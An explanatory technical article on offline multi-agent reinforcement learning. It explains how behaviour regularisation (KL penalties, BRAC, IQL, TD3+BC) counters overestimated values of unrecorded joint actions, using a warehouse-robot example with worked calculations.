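# Behaviour regularisation against out-of-distribution joint actions in offline multi-agent reinforcement learning

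## What does it mean to train a team of agents from a fixed dataset?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward instead of from examples of correct answers. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at the same time in the same environment. If they all share one reward, the problem is cooperative and the agents form a team. A team normally learns by trying actions, seeing what happens and adjusting. In offline multi-agent reinforcement learning, the team cannot practise in this way. It has to use a fixed dataset, which other agents or people produced earlier, to learn a way of acting that will work in the real environment.

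Behaviour regularisation methods keep the learned behaviour close to the behaviour in the dataset, through a penalty or a hard constraint. Without this restriction, a learner tends to choose combinations of actions that the dataset does not contain, and its estimates of their value are guesses.

### States, joint actions and a shared reward

One standard test of multi-agent reinforcement learning is a simulated warehouse. In the version that *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, robots fetch requested shelves and earn a reward of 1 for each delivery. An empty robot can drive underneath the shelves, but a loaded one must keep to the corridors. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists five actions for each robot: stay, move forward, rotate left, rotate right, and pick up or put down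 a shelf. *AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this warehouse to test coordination because some pathways are so narrow that only one robot can pass at a time.

Suppose two loaded robots are at opposite ends of such an aisle. The state $s$ is everything about the warehouse at that moment that affects what happens next: where each robot stands, which way it faces, what it carries, and which shelves are requested. The joint action $\boldsymbol{a} = (a_1, a_2)$ is the pair of actions the robots take in one step, and there are 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. After each joint action, the team receives a single shared reward $r$ and the warehouse moves to a next state $s'$. A policy $\pi(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s)$ assigns a probability to every joint action in every state.

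The value function tells how good a joint action is in the long run. It is the total reward to expect if the team takes $\boldsymbol{a}$ now and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,\boldsymbol{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ \boldsymbol{a}_0 = \boldsymbol{a} \,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that if robot 1 enters the aisle while robot 2 stays put, the team makes one delivery after four steps and another after eight. That joint action has a value of 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸, about 1.09. If both robots stay, the same sequence begins one step later and the value drops to 0.98. If both drive forward, they meet in the middle, and supposing they need six steps to get back to where they started,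 the value is 0.58. The value of "forward" for robot 1 therefore depends on what robot 2 does in the same step, which is the reason for working with joint actions.

Real robots rarely see the whole state. In the experiments of Matsunaga and colleagues, each robot sees only the 3 × 3 square of floor around it. The general model of cooperative learning therefore has each agent act on the history of its own observations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes this model in full. Matsunaga and colleagues, like many others, derive their method as if every agent saw $s$, which keeps the formulas short, and then extend it to partial views.

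### Learning without practice

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three ways of getting data. An online learner acts with its current policy and updates on the resulting experience. An off-policy learner also reuses old experience from a buffer, which it keeps adding to as it improves. An offline learner trains on a fixed dataset and has no contact with the environment until training is over.

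Learning from a fixed dataset is most clearly attractive where practice is expensive or dangerous, as in driving or healthcare. For teams, another reason is that a system may be quite easy to record while it runs but hard to simulate. *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Formanek, Beyers and colleagues, 2024) gives traffic control, ride-sharing fleets, railway networks and electricity grids as examples. Training online would require a simulator that is both fast and accurate, which is hard to build when many agents interact in ways nobody fully understands. Most research does not yet use real records, though. Researchers usually train a team online in a simulator and save its experience at various levels of skill, which is where dataset labels such as "random", "medium" and "expert" come from.

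The behaviour policy, $\mu(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s)$, is the policy that produced the data. It can be a mixture of several policies. For example, if the day-shift robots always yield to northbound traffic and the night-shift robots always yield to southbound traffic, the behaviour policy for a dataset that pools both shifts is a mixture of the two. The learner usually does not know $\mu$ and can only estimate it from the data.

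The simplest way to learn from a dataset is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each state. It does well if the recorded team was expert. Offline reinforcement learning tries to outperform the recorded policy by using the rewards to tell that policy's good decisions from its bad ones. The difficulty, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, is that the learner does not know the consequences of actions that nobody took and cannot check its predictions by trying them.

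Most methods alternate between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates the value function of the current policy, and it relies on a recursion: the value of a joint action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the team does next. For each record $(s, \boldsymbol{a}, r, s')$ the learner pushes its estimate towards a target,

$$Q(s,\boldsymbol{a}) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{a}' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\left[ Q(s',\boldsymbol{a}') \right]$$

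Policy improvement then changes $\pi$ to put more probability on joint actions with a high $Q$. Levine and colleagues explain that repeating this update would lead to the true value function if the learner could apply it exactly to every state and joint action. An offline learner falls far short of this condition. The reward and next state in the target come from the dataset, but the next joint action $\boldsymbol{a}'$ comes from the policy being trained, which may choose one that is not in the dataset. The $Q$ values of such joint actions are guesses, and policy improvement favours those that are too high.

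### Training together, acting apart

Once the robots are at work, each has to decide on its own. One could let a central computer choose the joint action instead, but Amato points out that this assumes fast, free and perfect communication, and that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. The most common arrangement is therefore centralised training with decentralised execution. During training the algorithm may use everything: the full state, all agents' actions, all their policies. During execution each agent uses only what it can observe. (Work on this arrangement sometimes calls the training phase "offline" too. Amato notes that the word there means only that training happens somewhere other than the place of use, typically in a simulator, and has nothing to do with a fixed dataset.)

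Decentralised execution determines the form of the final policy. In general a joint policy for two robots is $\pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid s, a_1)$, where robot 2 chooses after learning what robot 1 has chosen. Without that message the policy has to be factorised, which means that each agent draws its action independently and the joint probability is a product:

$$\pi(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

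For eight robots with five actions each, a factorised policy needs 40 probabilities per state, while an unrestricted table of joint actions would need 390,625. However, a factorised policy cannot pick exactly one robot at random to go, because each robot chooses its action independently.

Value decomposition similarly simplifies the value function by building the team's $Q$ from one value function $Q_i$ per agent. The simplest form, the value decomposition network (VDN), adds these together, so that $Q(s,\boldsymbol{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(s,a_i)$. QMIX, a widely used successor, allows any combination that never decreases when an individual value increases.

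The property that makes such a construction useful is the Individual-Global-Max (IGM) condition. It holds when the best joint action is exactly the one that results if every agent picks its own best action:

$$\arg\max_{\boldsymbol{a}} Q(s,\boldsymbol{a}) = \left( \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(s,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(s,a_n) \right)$$

Eight agents can then find the team's best choice by looking at 40 numbers. VDN and QMIX satisfy the condition by construction, though the resulting $Q$ may fit the true one badly. Amato's warning about QMIX applies to cases like the narrow aisle, where an agent's right action depends on what others do in the same step.

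### Measuring the distance from recorded behaviour

To keep a learned policy close to the behaviour policy one needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given state,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_{\boldsymbol{a}} \pi(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s)}{\mu(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ is the average, over the joint actions that $\pi$ takes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each action is under $\pi$ than under $\mu$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so it generally differs from $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$.

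The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal in the aisle example. Suppose that robot 1 goes while robot 2 stays in half the records, and robot 2 goes while robot 1 stays in the other half. A learned policy that always sends robot 1 alone has $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) = \log 2$, about 0.69, even though it never takes one of the two joint actions in the data. If the policy sends both robots forward even once in a hundred times, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ is infinite, because the formula divides by a probability of zero. $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$, by contrast, is infinite for the policy that always sends robot 1 alone, because the data contain an action that this policy never takes. It is only 0.69 for a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all four combinations of going and staying, although half of that policy's choices appear nowhere in the records.

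*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) describes minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ as mode-seeking and minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$ as mean-seeking. The first lets the policy concentrate on one part of the recorded behaviour but keeps it within that behaviour. The second, which is equivalent to behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood, makes the policy cover everything recorded, even if it also gives probability to unrecorded actions in between. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ is the better direction for avoiding OOD actions because, as *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, a constraint of this kind forces $\pi$ to zero wherever the behaviour policy $\mu$ is zero.

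In practice the divergence is usually finite, because the learner works with an estimate of $\mu$, and a neural network with a standard output layer gives every action some positive probability. If the estimate for a joint action missing from the dataset is one in a million, a policy that always chooses that action has a divergence of about 13.8. This is a large penalty, but a large enough error in the value function can outweigh it.

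### How much of the joint action space can a dataset cover?

Imagine a dataset with 10,000 records of one and the same state, each robot having five actions. No dataset can cover more joint actions than it has records, which sets a ceiling:

| Agents | Joint actions | Most that 10,000 records can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100% |
| 4 | 625 | 100% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 64% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 2.6% |
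| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.1% |

Now suppose the eight robots acted at random while being recorded. Each robot would take each of its five actions about 2,000 times. The dataset would cover every robot's individual actions, but at least 97.4% of the joint actions would be missing. *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (Jin and Montana, 2026) calls this the combinatorial coverage gap. The example understates the problem, since in most tasks the same state hardly ever recurs exactly, and a learner has to generalise across similar states as well as across actions.

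Coverage of 2.6% can be enough if the data include the good joint actions, since a team does not need data on every bad one. The percentage alone does not measure difficulty. But when the learner searches for the highest value, it also considers the other 97.4%.

A joint action is unseen if the dataset has no record of it in a given state. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the behaviour policy takes it there with zero or negligible probability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) gives a similar definition, in which OOD actions are those outside the behaviour policy's support, the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. The random robots took every joint action with the same probability, 1 in 390,625, so the missing ones are missing by chance, and more recording would capture them. For the aisle robots that always take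 turns, "both forward" is OOD although each robot goes forward in half the records, and more recording of those robots would never produce it.

The two cases are hard to tell apart from the dataset alone. If a joint action never appears in 10,000 independent records, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.03%, but with the random robots every joint action has a probability a hundred times smaller than that. Some definitions therefore drop the distinction. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines support by the dataset, counting only actions whose recorded frequency passes a small threshold, so any unseen action is also unsupported.

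Knowing how the data were collected helps a learner go further beyond them. Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, single out the case where the behaviour policy was factorised because the agents acted independently during data collection. They consider this common in practice, for instance with independent human demonstrators or separately trained agents. The recorded team could then have taken any combination of individually common actions, and an unseen joint action often differs from a recorded one in a single agent's action. If the recorded team coordinated tightly, changing one agent's action may be enough to take the joint action out of distribution.

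## Why does maximising a learned value function lead to actions the data never showed?

A learner trains its value function only on the joint actions in the dataset, but the function gives an estimate for every joint action. For a joint action outside the dataset, the estimate depends on the function's initial values and on how training on the recorded actions changes its estimates for others. Extrapolation error is the gap between this estimate and the true value.

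In the aisle, suppose the records contain only robot 1 going alone and robot 2 going alone, each with a value of 1.09. Suppose also that the learner uses the additive form of value decomposition. To fit the records exactly it needs

$$Q_1(\text{go}) + Q_2(\text{stay}) = 1.09, \qquad Q_1(\text{stay}) + Q_2(\text{go}) = 1.09$$

Adding the two equations shows that the estimates for "both go" and "both stay" must sum to 2.18. Their true values are 0.58 and 0.98, which sum to 1.56, so the learner overestimates at least one of them. Unless both estimates are exactly 1.09, one of the two looks better than any joint action in the data. Which one depends on the starting values.

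The problem arises even when values are stored in a plain table, without value decomposition or a neural network. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named extrapolation error and analysed this case in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They proved that Q-learning, whose target uses the highest value in the next state, finds the optimal values of a different environment when trained on a fixed dataset. In that environment, recorded actions lead to the next states in the data, in the recorded proportions, but any unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If that initial value is 5 and no recorded action has a value above 1.09, the optimal policy in this environment is to take an unrecorded action immediately.

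Missing records are the main source of the error, but some error remains on recorded actions too. Fujimoto and colleagues add that when outcomes are partly random, a few records may not reflect what usually happens. Training also weights actions by how often they occur in the data, so a network may fit the rare ones badly even if the learned policy takes them often.

### Maximisation picks out the overestimates

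Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative. Suppose that 100 unseen joint actions are all truly worth 0, and that their estimates carry independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate then has an expected value of 0, but the highest of them has an expected value of 2.51. The learner picks the action with the highest estimate, so it overestimates the value of its chosen action by 2.51 on average.

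| Unseen joint actions | Expected highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 25 (two robots, five actions each) | 1.97 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 390,625 (eight robots) | 4.7 |

This is a case of a general inequality, which *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) gives as the classical source of overestimation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\boldsymbol{a}} \hat{Q}(s,\boldsymbol{a})\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\boldsymbol{a}} \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(s,\boldsymbol{a})\right]$$

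The hat marks a noisy estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues trace the point to Thrun and Schwartz (1993).

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of joint actions. Going from two robots to eight multiplies the joint actions by 15,625 but the expected highest estimate by only about 2.4. The chance that some unseen action is estimated above a good recorded one rises much faster. Suppose the dataset contains one joint action, and the learner estimates its value correctly as 1. A single unseen action with a true value of 0 gets a higher estimate 16% of the time. With 10 such actions, at least one gets a higher estimate 82% of the time, and with the 24 other joint actions of two robots, 98% of the time.

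A network gives similar actions similar estimates, so their errors are correlated, not independent as the table assumes. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the expected maximum falls by half, to about 1.25 for 100 actions, so the table is too pessimistic in this respect.

But correlated errors can also push the learner consistently in one direction. Fujimoto and colleagues give a small example in which the dataset contains only optimal behaviour and no noise. Action B in state 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, where action A gives no reward and leads back to state 1. The dataset has one record of each. The method in the example estimates an action's value from records of the same action in other states. Since each action has only one record, the method gives it the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, that value is 5.26 for B and 4.74 for A.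 The resulting policy chooses B in both states, although B gives no reward in state 2 and the dataset has no record of it there.

Deep networks can produce a similar effect. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* analyses a network with a separate output for each action. When an update raises the value of a rewarded action, it also raises that action's value in the next state, because consecutive states usually look much alike. The values of the other actions don't rise comparably, so the rewarded action comes to have the highest estimated value in the next state, whether or not anyone took it there.

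When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the errors also depend on where an action lies relative to the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum possible size, whereas the actions that maximised the learned value function almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range. The paper's explanation is that the estimated values can keep rising beyond the range of the recorded actions because there are no data there to correct them. A rise along a single dimension of the action can be enough to move the maximising action outside that range, and each agent in a team adds dimensions.

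### Bootstrapping carries the error to recorded actions

The errors described so far are in the value estimates for actions outside the dataset. They spread to the estimates for recorded actions through bootstrapping, in which one estimate is used to train another through the update targets.

Suppose that in every state the maximisation adds an overestimate of $\varepsilon$ on top of any error already there. The first update passes $\gamma\varepsilon$ to the recorded action one step earlier. On the next round that error is itself part of a target, and the total becomes $\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon$. Continuing in this way gives

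$$\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \gamma^3\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor is 9 at a discount of 0.9 and 99 at the commonly used discount of 0.99. If the reward is never more than 1 per step, the highest possible true value at 0.99 is 100, yet an overestimate of 2.51 in every state would add about 248 to the learned values. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes that the policy meets a new overestimate at every step. Steps where the policy chooses a recorded action add no new overestimate.

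In this calculation $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, so the error eventually settles, but with a network it may not. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global Moderate Generalization* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the values of unrecorded joint actions enter the targets for recorded ones, and updating the recorded values changes the unrecorded ones through the network. Suppose the estimate for an unrecorded next action is always 2% above the estimate for the recorded action being updated. Leaving rewards aside, each update multiplies the value by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, so the value doubles roughly every 70 updates without limit. The policy follows the growing value because, according to *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, targets that are too high also reinforce the choice of the bad actions that produced them.

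An online learner breaks this loop by acting. If two robots overestimate the value of "both go", they try it, meet in the middle of the aisle and record what happened, and the estimate falls. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the error can even help online, because it leads the learner to explore where it has the least experience. Offline, the overestimate produces no new records, and further training only reuses the old ones.

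### Three datasets for one hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this diagnosis on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose the action with the highest estimate. In each of three experiments, a DDPG agent learned without ever acting, from data that another DDPG agent had produced:

- *Final buffer.* The acting agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions. The passive agent then learned from everything it had recorded, a large and varied dataset.
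- *Concurrent.* Both agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing dataset, but only one of them acted.
- *Imitation.* A fully trained agent recorded a million steps of expert behaviour.

The passive agent did significantly worse than the acting one in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents had the same algorithm and the same records, so neither the quality nor the quantity of the data can explain why the passive agent did worse in every trial. The difference was that the data contained the acting agent's choices and mistakes, but not the passive agent's. The acting agent's value estimates stayed highly stable throughout.

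The imitation experiment had the best data of the three, but the agent failed to learn at all. It soon moved to actions the expert did not take because it overestimated their value, and its estimates then diverged. Behaviour cloning did better than every other method on this dataset, so the data did contain what an agent needed.

These comparisons show that value estimates fail when the data come from a different policy, but they do not by themselves show that unrecorded actions are the cause. The same paper gives more direct evidence in a test of its own algorithm, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). In BCQ, a generative model proposes actions like those in the dataset, and the learner may adjust them within a set limit. On the expert data, performance dropped clearly and the value estimates became less stable as the limit widened.

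### How the error grows in a team

*Believe What You See* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) extends this analysis to teams. It calls a state together with a joint action a seen pair if the dataset contains it and an unseen pair otherwise. In an environment without randomness, a single record of a seen pair gives its exact outcome, so any error in that pair's value must come from unseen pairs through the targets.

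Let $\varepsilon_b$ be the errors that arise at the unseen pairs and $\varepsilon_s$ the resulting errors at the seen ones. Let $P_{s,u}$ hold the probabilities that the policy moves from a seen pair to an unseen pair in the next step, and $P_{s,s}$ the probabilities that it moves to another seen pair. Their theorem is

$$\|\varepsilon_s\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\|P_{s,u}\|_\infty}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma\,\|P_{s,s}\|_\infty\right)}\;\|\varepsilon_b\|_\infty$$

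The bars stand for the worst case: the largest error at any pair, or the largest total probability from any seen pair. If the policy never leaves the dataset, the right-hand side is zero. If every step leads to an unseen pair, the factor is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ again. Yang and colleagues describe the spread as proportional to $\|P_{s,u}\|_\infty$, but a policy that leaves the data more often also stays in it less often, so the denominator changes too. For a policy that leaves with the same probability from every seen pair, at a discount of 0.99, the formula gives:

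| Chance of an unseen pair at each step | Largest possible error at seen pairs, as a multiple of $\|\varepsilon_b\|_\infty$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 9 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 10% | 91 |
| 100% | 99 |

A policy that strays from the data once in a hundred steps can already suffer half the worst possible damage, because the risk accumulates over the roughly 100 steps that matter at this discount factor.

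The number of agents does not appear in the theorem. Yang and colleagues argue separately that the coverage gap widens with each agent, making a learned policy more likely to hit an unseen pair. Amato accordingly summarises the result as a dependence on the size of the action space relative to the dataset. This fairly describes what tends to happen to a policy that maximises freely, but the bound depends on the policy, and $P_{s,u} = 0$ for a team of any size that only repeats recorded joint actions.

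Jin and Montana prove that if the recorded agents acted independently, the distribution shift and value error grow linearly with the number of agents whose recorded actions are replaced. They contrast this with exponential growth for arbitrary changes to the joint action.

Yang and colleagues tested this effect in a game with two states, where each agent has two actions. The team earns 1 when every agent picks the right action and 0 otherwise, and some joint actions move it irreversibly from the starting state to the other one. The researchers trained a multi-agent version of BCQ and their own method, Implicit Constraint Q-learning (ICQ), on 32 recorded trajectories of up to 100 steps, with the same number of rewarded trajectories for each team size. ICQ's targets use only recorded joint actions. The true values are similar for teams of two and four, but BCQ's estimates diverged with four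 agents over two million training steps, while ICQ's stayed accurate for both team sizes.

This fits the theorem, but the game is too small to test the claim about exponential growth well. Four agents with two actions each have 16 joint actions, so up to 3,200 records had to cover at most 32 pairs. If some pairs were still missing, the recorded team had probably settled into a few joint actions, and more records of the same behaviour would hardly have helped. BCQ also relies on its generative model to exclude unseen pairs, so errors in that model may explain part of the failure.

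The same paper's experiments on StarCraft II, a video game in which teams of units fight each other, are larger but less direct. Three methods that evaluate unrecorded joint actions, including BCQ and plain QMIX, did poorly. Behaviour cloning, which has no value function to maximise, did reasonably well. On one map, the paper also kept ICQ's policy training but replaced its value estimation with two standard procedures. The estimated values became wrong and the returns fell, which is clearer evidence that value estimation is the weak spot than the comparison between whole methods.

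## What does behaviour regularisation do to a single learner?

Offline policy improvement fails because nothing stops the policy from moving to actions whose values the learner has overestimated. Behaviour regularisation penalises that move. The idea is easiest to follow for a single learner that chooses one action $a$ in each state, and the methods for teams build on the same formulas with the joint action in place of $a$.

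### A price for leaving the data

In each state the learner looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[ Q(s,a) \right] \;-\; \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \mu(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary policy improvement. The second is the KL divergence from the behaviour policy, multiplied by the regularisation strength $\alpha$. With a large $\alpha$, even a small departure from the behaviour policy improves the objective only if it brings a large gain in value.

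The problem has an exact solution. Hold $Q$ fixed and treat the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ as the unknowns. They have to sum to 1, so add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha\left( \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} + 1 \right) - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives $\mu(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$ times a factor that is the same for every action in the state. The sum condition fixes that factor:

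$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

The KL divergence is convex in $\pi$, so this is the maximum. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) derives the same form from a more general family of divergences, and *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version for continuous actions, with an integral in place of the sum. A later section discusses whether the formula for a team splits into one factor per agent.

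The solution multiplies each action's recorded probability, $\mu(a \mid s)$, by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. An action with $\mu(a \mid s) = 0$ therefore keeps probability zero, however high its estimated value. Taking such an action would make the divergence infinite, so *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) allows regularised values of minus infinity.

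Suppose a robot at the mouth of the aisle stayed in 60% of its records and went in 40%, where staying has a value of 1 and going has a value of 1.5. It never put down its shelf there, but the learner wrongly estimates the value of doing so at 5. The table gives the solution for three regularisation strengths. The last column gives the probability of putting down the shelf if the learner estimates $\mu$ with a network that assigns this action a probability of one in a million instead of zero.

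| $\alpha$ | Stay | Go | Put down shelf ($\mu = 0$) | Put down shelf ($\mu$ estimated at $10^{-6}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.8% | 41.2% | 0 | 0.00015% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 0 | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0 | almost 100% |

At $\alpha = 10$ the robot stays close to its recorded behaviour. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it uses the records well if $\mu$ is exact, but the tiny error in the estimate of $\mu$ makes it favour the overestimated action. The switch happens at an $\alpha$ of about 0.27. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) covers the limiting case, where shrinking $\alpha$ to zero recovers ordinary maximisation if the reference policy gives every action some probability.

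### Putting the penalty into a learning algorithm

The formula solves one state for a fixed $Q$, but $Q$ changes during training. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of building the penalty into a complete algorithm. Their framework, the behaviour regularised actor critic (BRAC), always penalises the policy during policy improvement. It can also include the penalty in policy evaluation, where the target becomes

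$$r + \gamma \left( Q(s',a') - \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s'), \mu(\cdot \mid s')\big) \right)$$

with $D$ standing for the KL divergence or another measure of distance. An action then loses value if it leads to states where the policy departs from the data.

Wu and colleagues tested the variants on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million steps for each. The data came from partly trained policies, mostly with added noise. Penalising the divergence in policy evaluation gave slightly better results in most cases. The choice of divergence made no consistent difference, and a fixed $\alpha$ did modestly better than an automatically adjusted one. The KL version clearly outperformed BCQ, which restricts the available actions instead of penalising a divergence.

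Before making these comparisons, the researchers tried six learning rates and five regularisation strengths $\alpha$ for every variant and robot. They kept the combination that scored best in the real environment, where an offline learner cannot test its settings. They also checked whether the learned values could guide the choice instead, but found them a poor indicator of performance. Reusing one divergence's best settings for another led to the wrong conclusion that KL was worse. Choosing $\alpha$ is even harder for a team, as a later section explains.

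The basic design is still in use. *Q-Flow* (2026) describes penalising only the policy as the simplest form of behaviour-regularised learning, while *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) regularises both the policy and the value function.

However, a penalty on the policy does not guarantee stable values. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, proved that under certain assumptions about how the network generalises, the policy's estimated value rises after every update even if the policy stays close to the data. To address this, they add a penalty on steep slopes in the value function. They also found that the choice of divergence can matter when the recorded actions form two separate clusters. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples from two policies by their similarity, can then be smallest for a policy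 in the gap between the clusters, where the KL divergence from $\mu$ is large.

### Imitating the better recorded actions

The closed form also leads to a method that never has to ask for the value of an unrecorded action during policy improvement. Take $\pi^*$ as a target and train a network $\pi$ to match it by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi)$. Since $\pi^*$ is the behaviour policy times a weight, an average over $\pi^*$ is a weighted average over the records. The learner therefore maximises

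$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ \exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\alpha\big)\, \log \pi(a \mid s) \right], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $V(s)$ is the value of the state. The advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than that baseline. Subtracting $V(s)$ changes all weights in a state by the same factor, so the proportions between actions stay the same. This is behaviour cloning with unequal weights. For the robot at the aisle with $\alpha = 1$, and with the average recorded value of 1.2 as the baseline, each record of going has a weight of 1.35 and each record of staying 0.82. The false estimate for putting down the shelf plays no part, because there is no record to weight.

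However, the advantage depends on $Q$, and the usual targets for $Q$ still evaluate whatever action the policy chooses next. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed this step too. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), is a form of in-sample learning, because it evaluates only recorded actions throughout. It estimates the value of the best recorded action in a state with an expectile, the number $m$ that minimises

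$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(x < m)\right| (x - m)^2 \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the value of a recorded action, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$ the expectile is the mean. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to values above $m$ and pulls $m$ towards the maximum. If half the recorded actions in a state have value 0 and half have value 1, the expectile at $\tau = 0.9$ is 0.9. If only one in ten has value 1, the expectile is 0.5, so $\tau$ must be closer to 1 for $m$ to approach the value of a good but rare action.

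IQL sets $V(s)$ to this expectile and trains $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$. Kostrikov and colleagues keep the two functions separate because an expectile taken directly over the targets could be high due to a lucky transition rather than a good action. They prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, the method recovers the best values attainable with actions in the behaviour policy's support. IQL learns the policy by advantage-weighted imitation, and the policy does not affect the values.

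### Plain imitation as the penalty

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used an even simpler constraint. They took TD3, an online algorithm whose policy picks a single action $\pi(s)$ in each state, and added a squared-error imitation term. Training over the $N$ recorded pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ then minimises

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \big(a_i - \pi(s_i)\big)^2 - \lambda\, Q\big(s_i, \pi(s_i)\big) \Big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{average of } |Q| \text{ over the data}}$$

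Dividing by the average of $|Q|$ matters because the scale of $Q$ depends on the reward, while the imitation term has a fixed range, at most 4 for an action between −1 and 1. The constant defaults to 2.5, and Fujimoto and Gu call it $\alpha$. A larger value of their $\alpha$ means less imitation, the reverse of the convention here.

The resulting method, TD3+BC, also normalises the state features and needs no model of the behaviour policy. On 15 datasets from D4RL, a public benchmark of simulated robot tasks, it scored a total of 979, against 764 for conservative Q-learning and 595 for behaviour cloning. A version of BRAC that penalises only the policy had earlier scored 284, less than half the behaviour cloning score. BRAC and TD3+BC belong to the same family, so implementation and tuning may account for as much of the gap between them as the type of penalty. TD3+BC performed about as well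 at settings of 2 and 3 as at 2.5, but its scores dropped on some tasks at 1 and at 4. Without the imitation term, it failed on nearly every dataset except some of those with random data.

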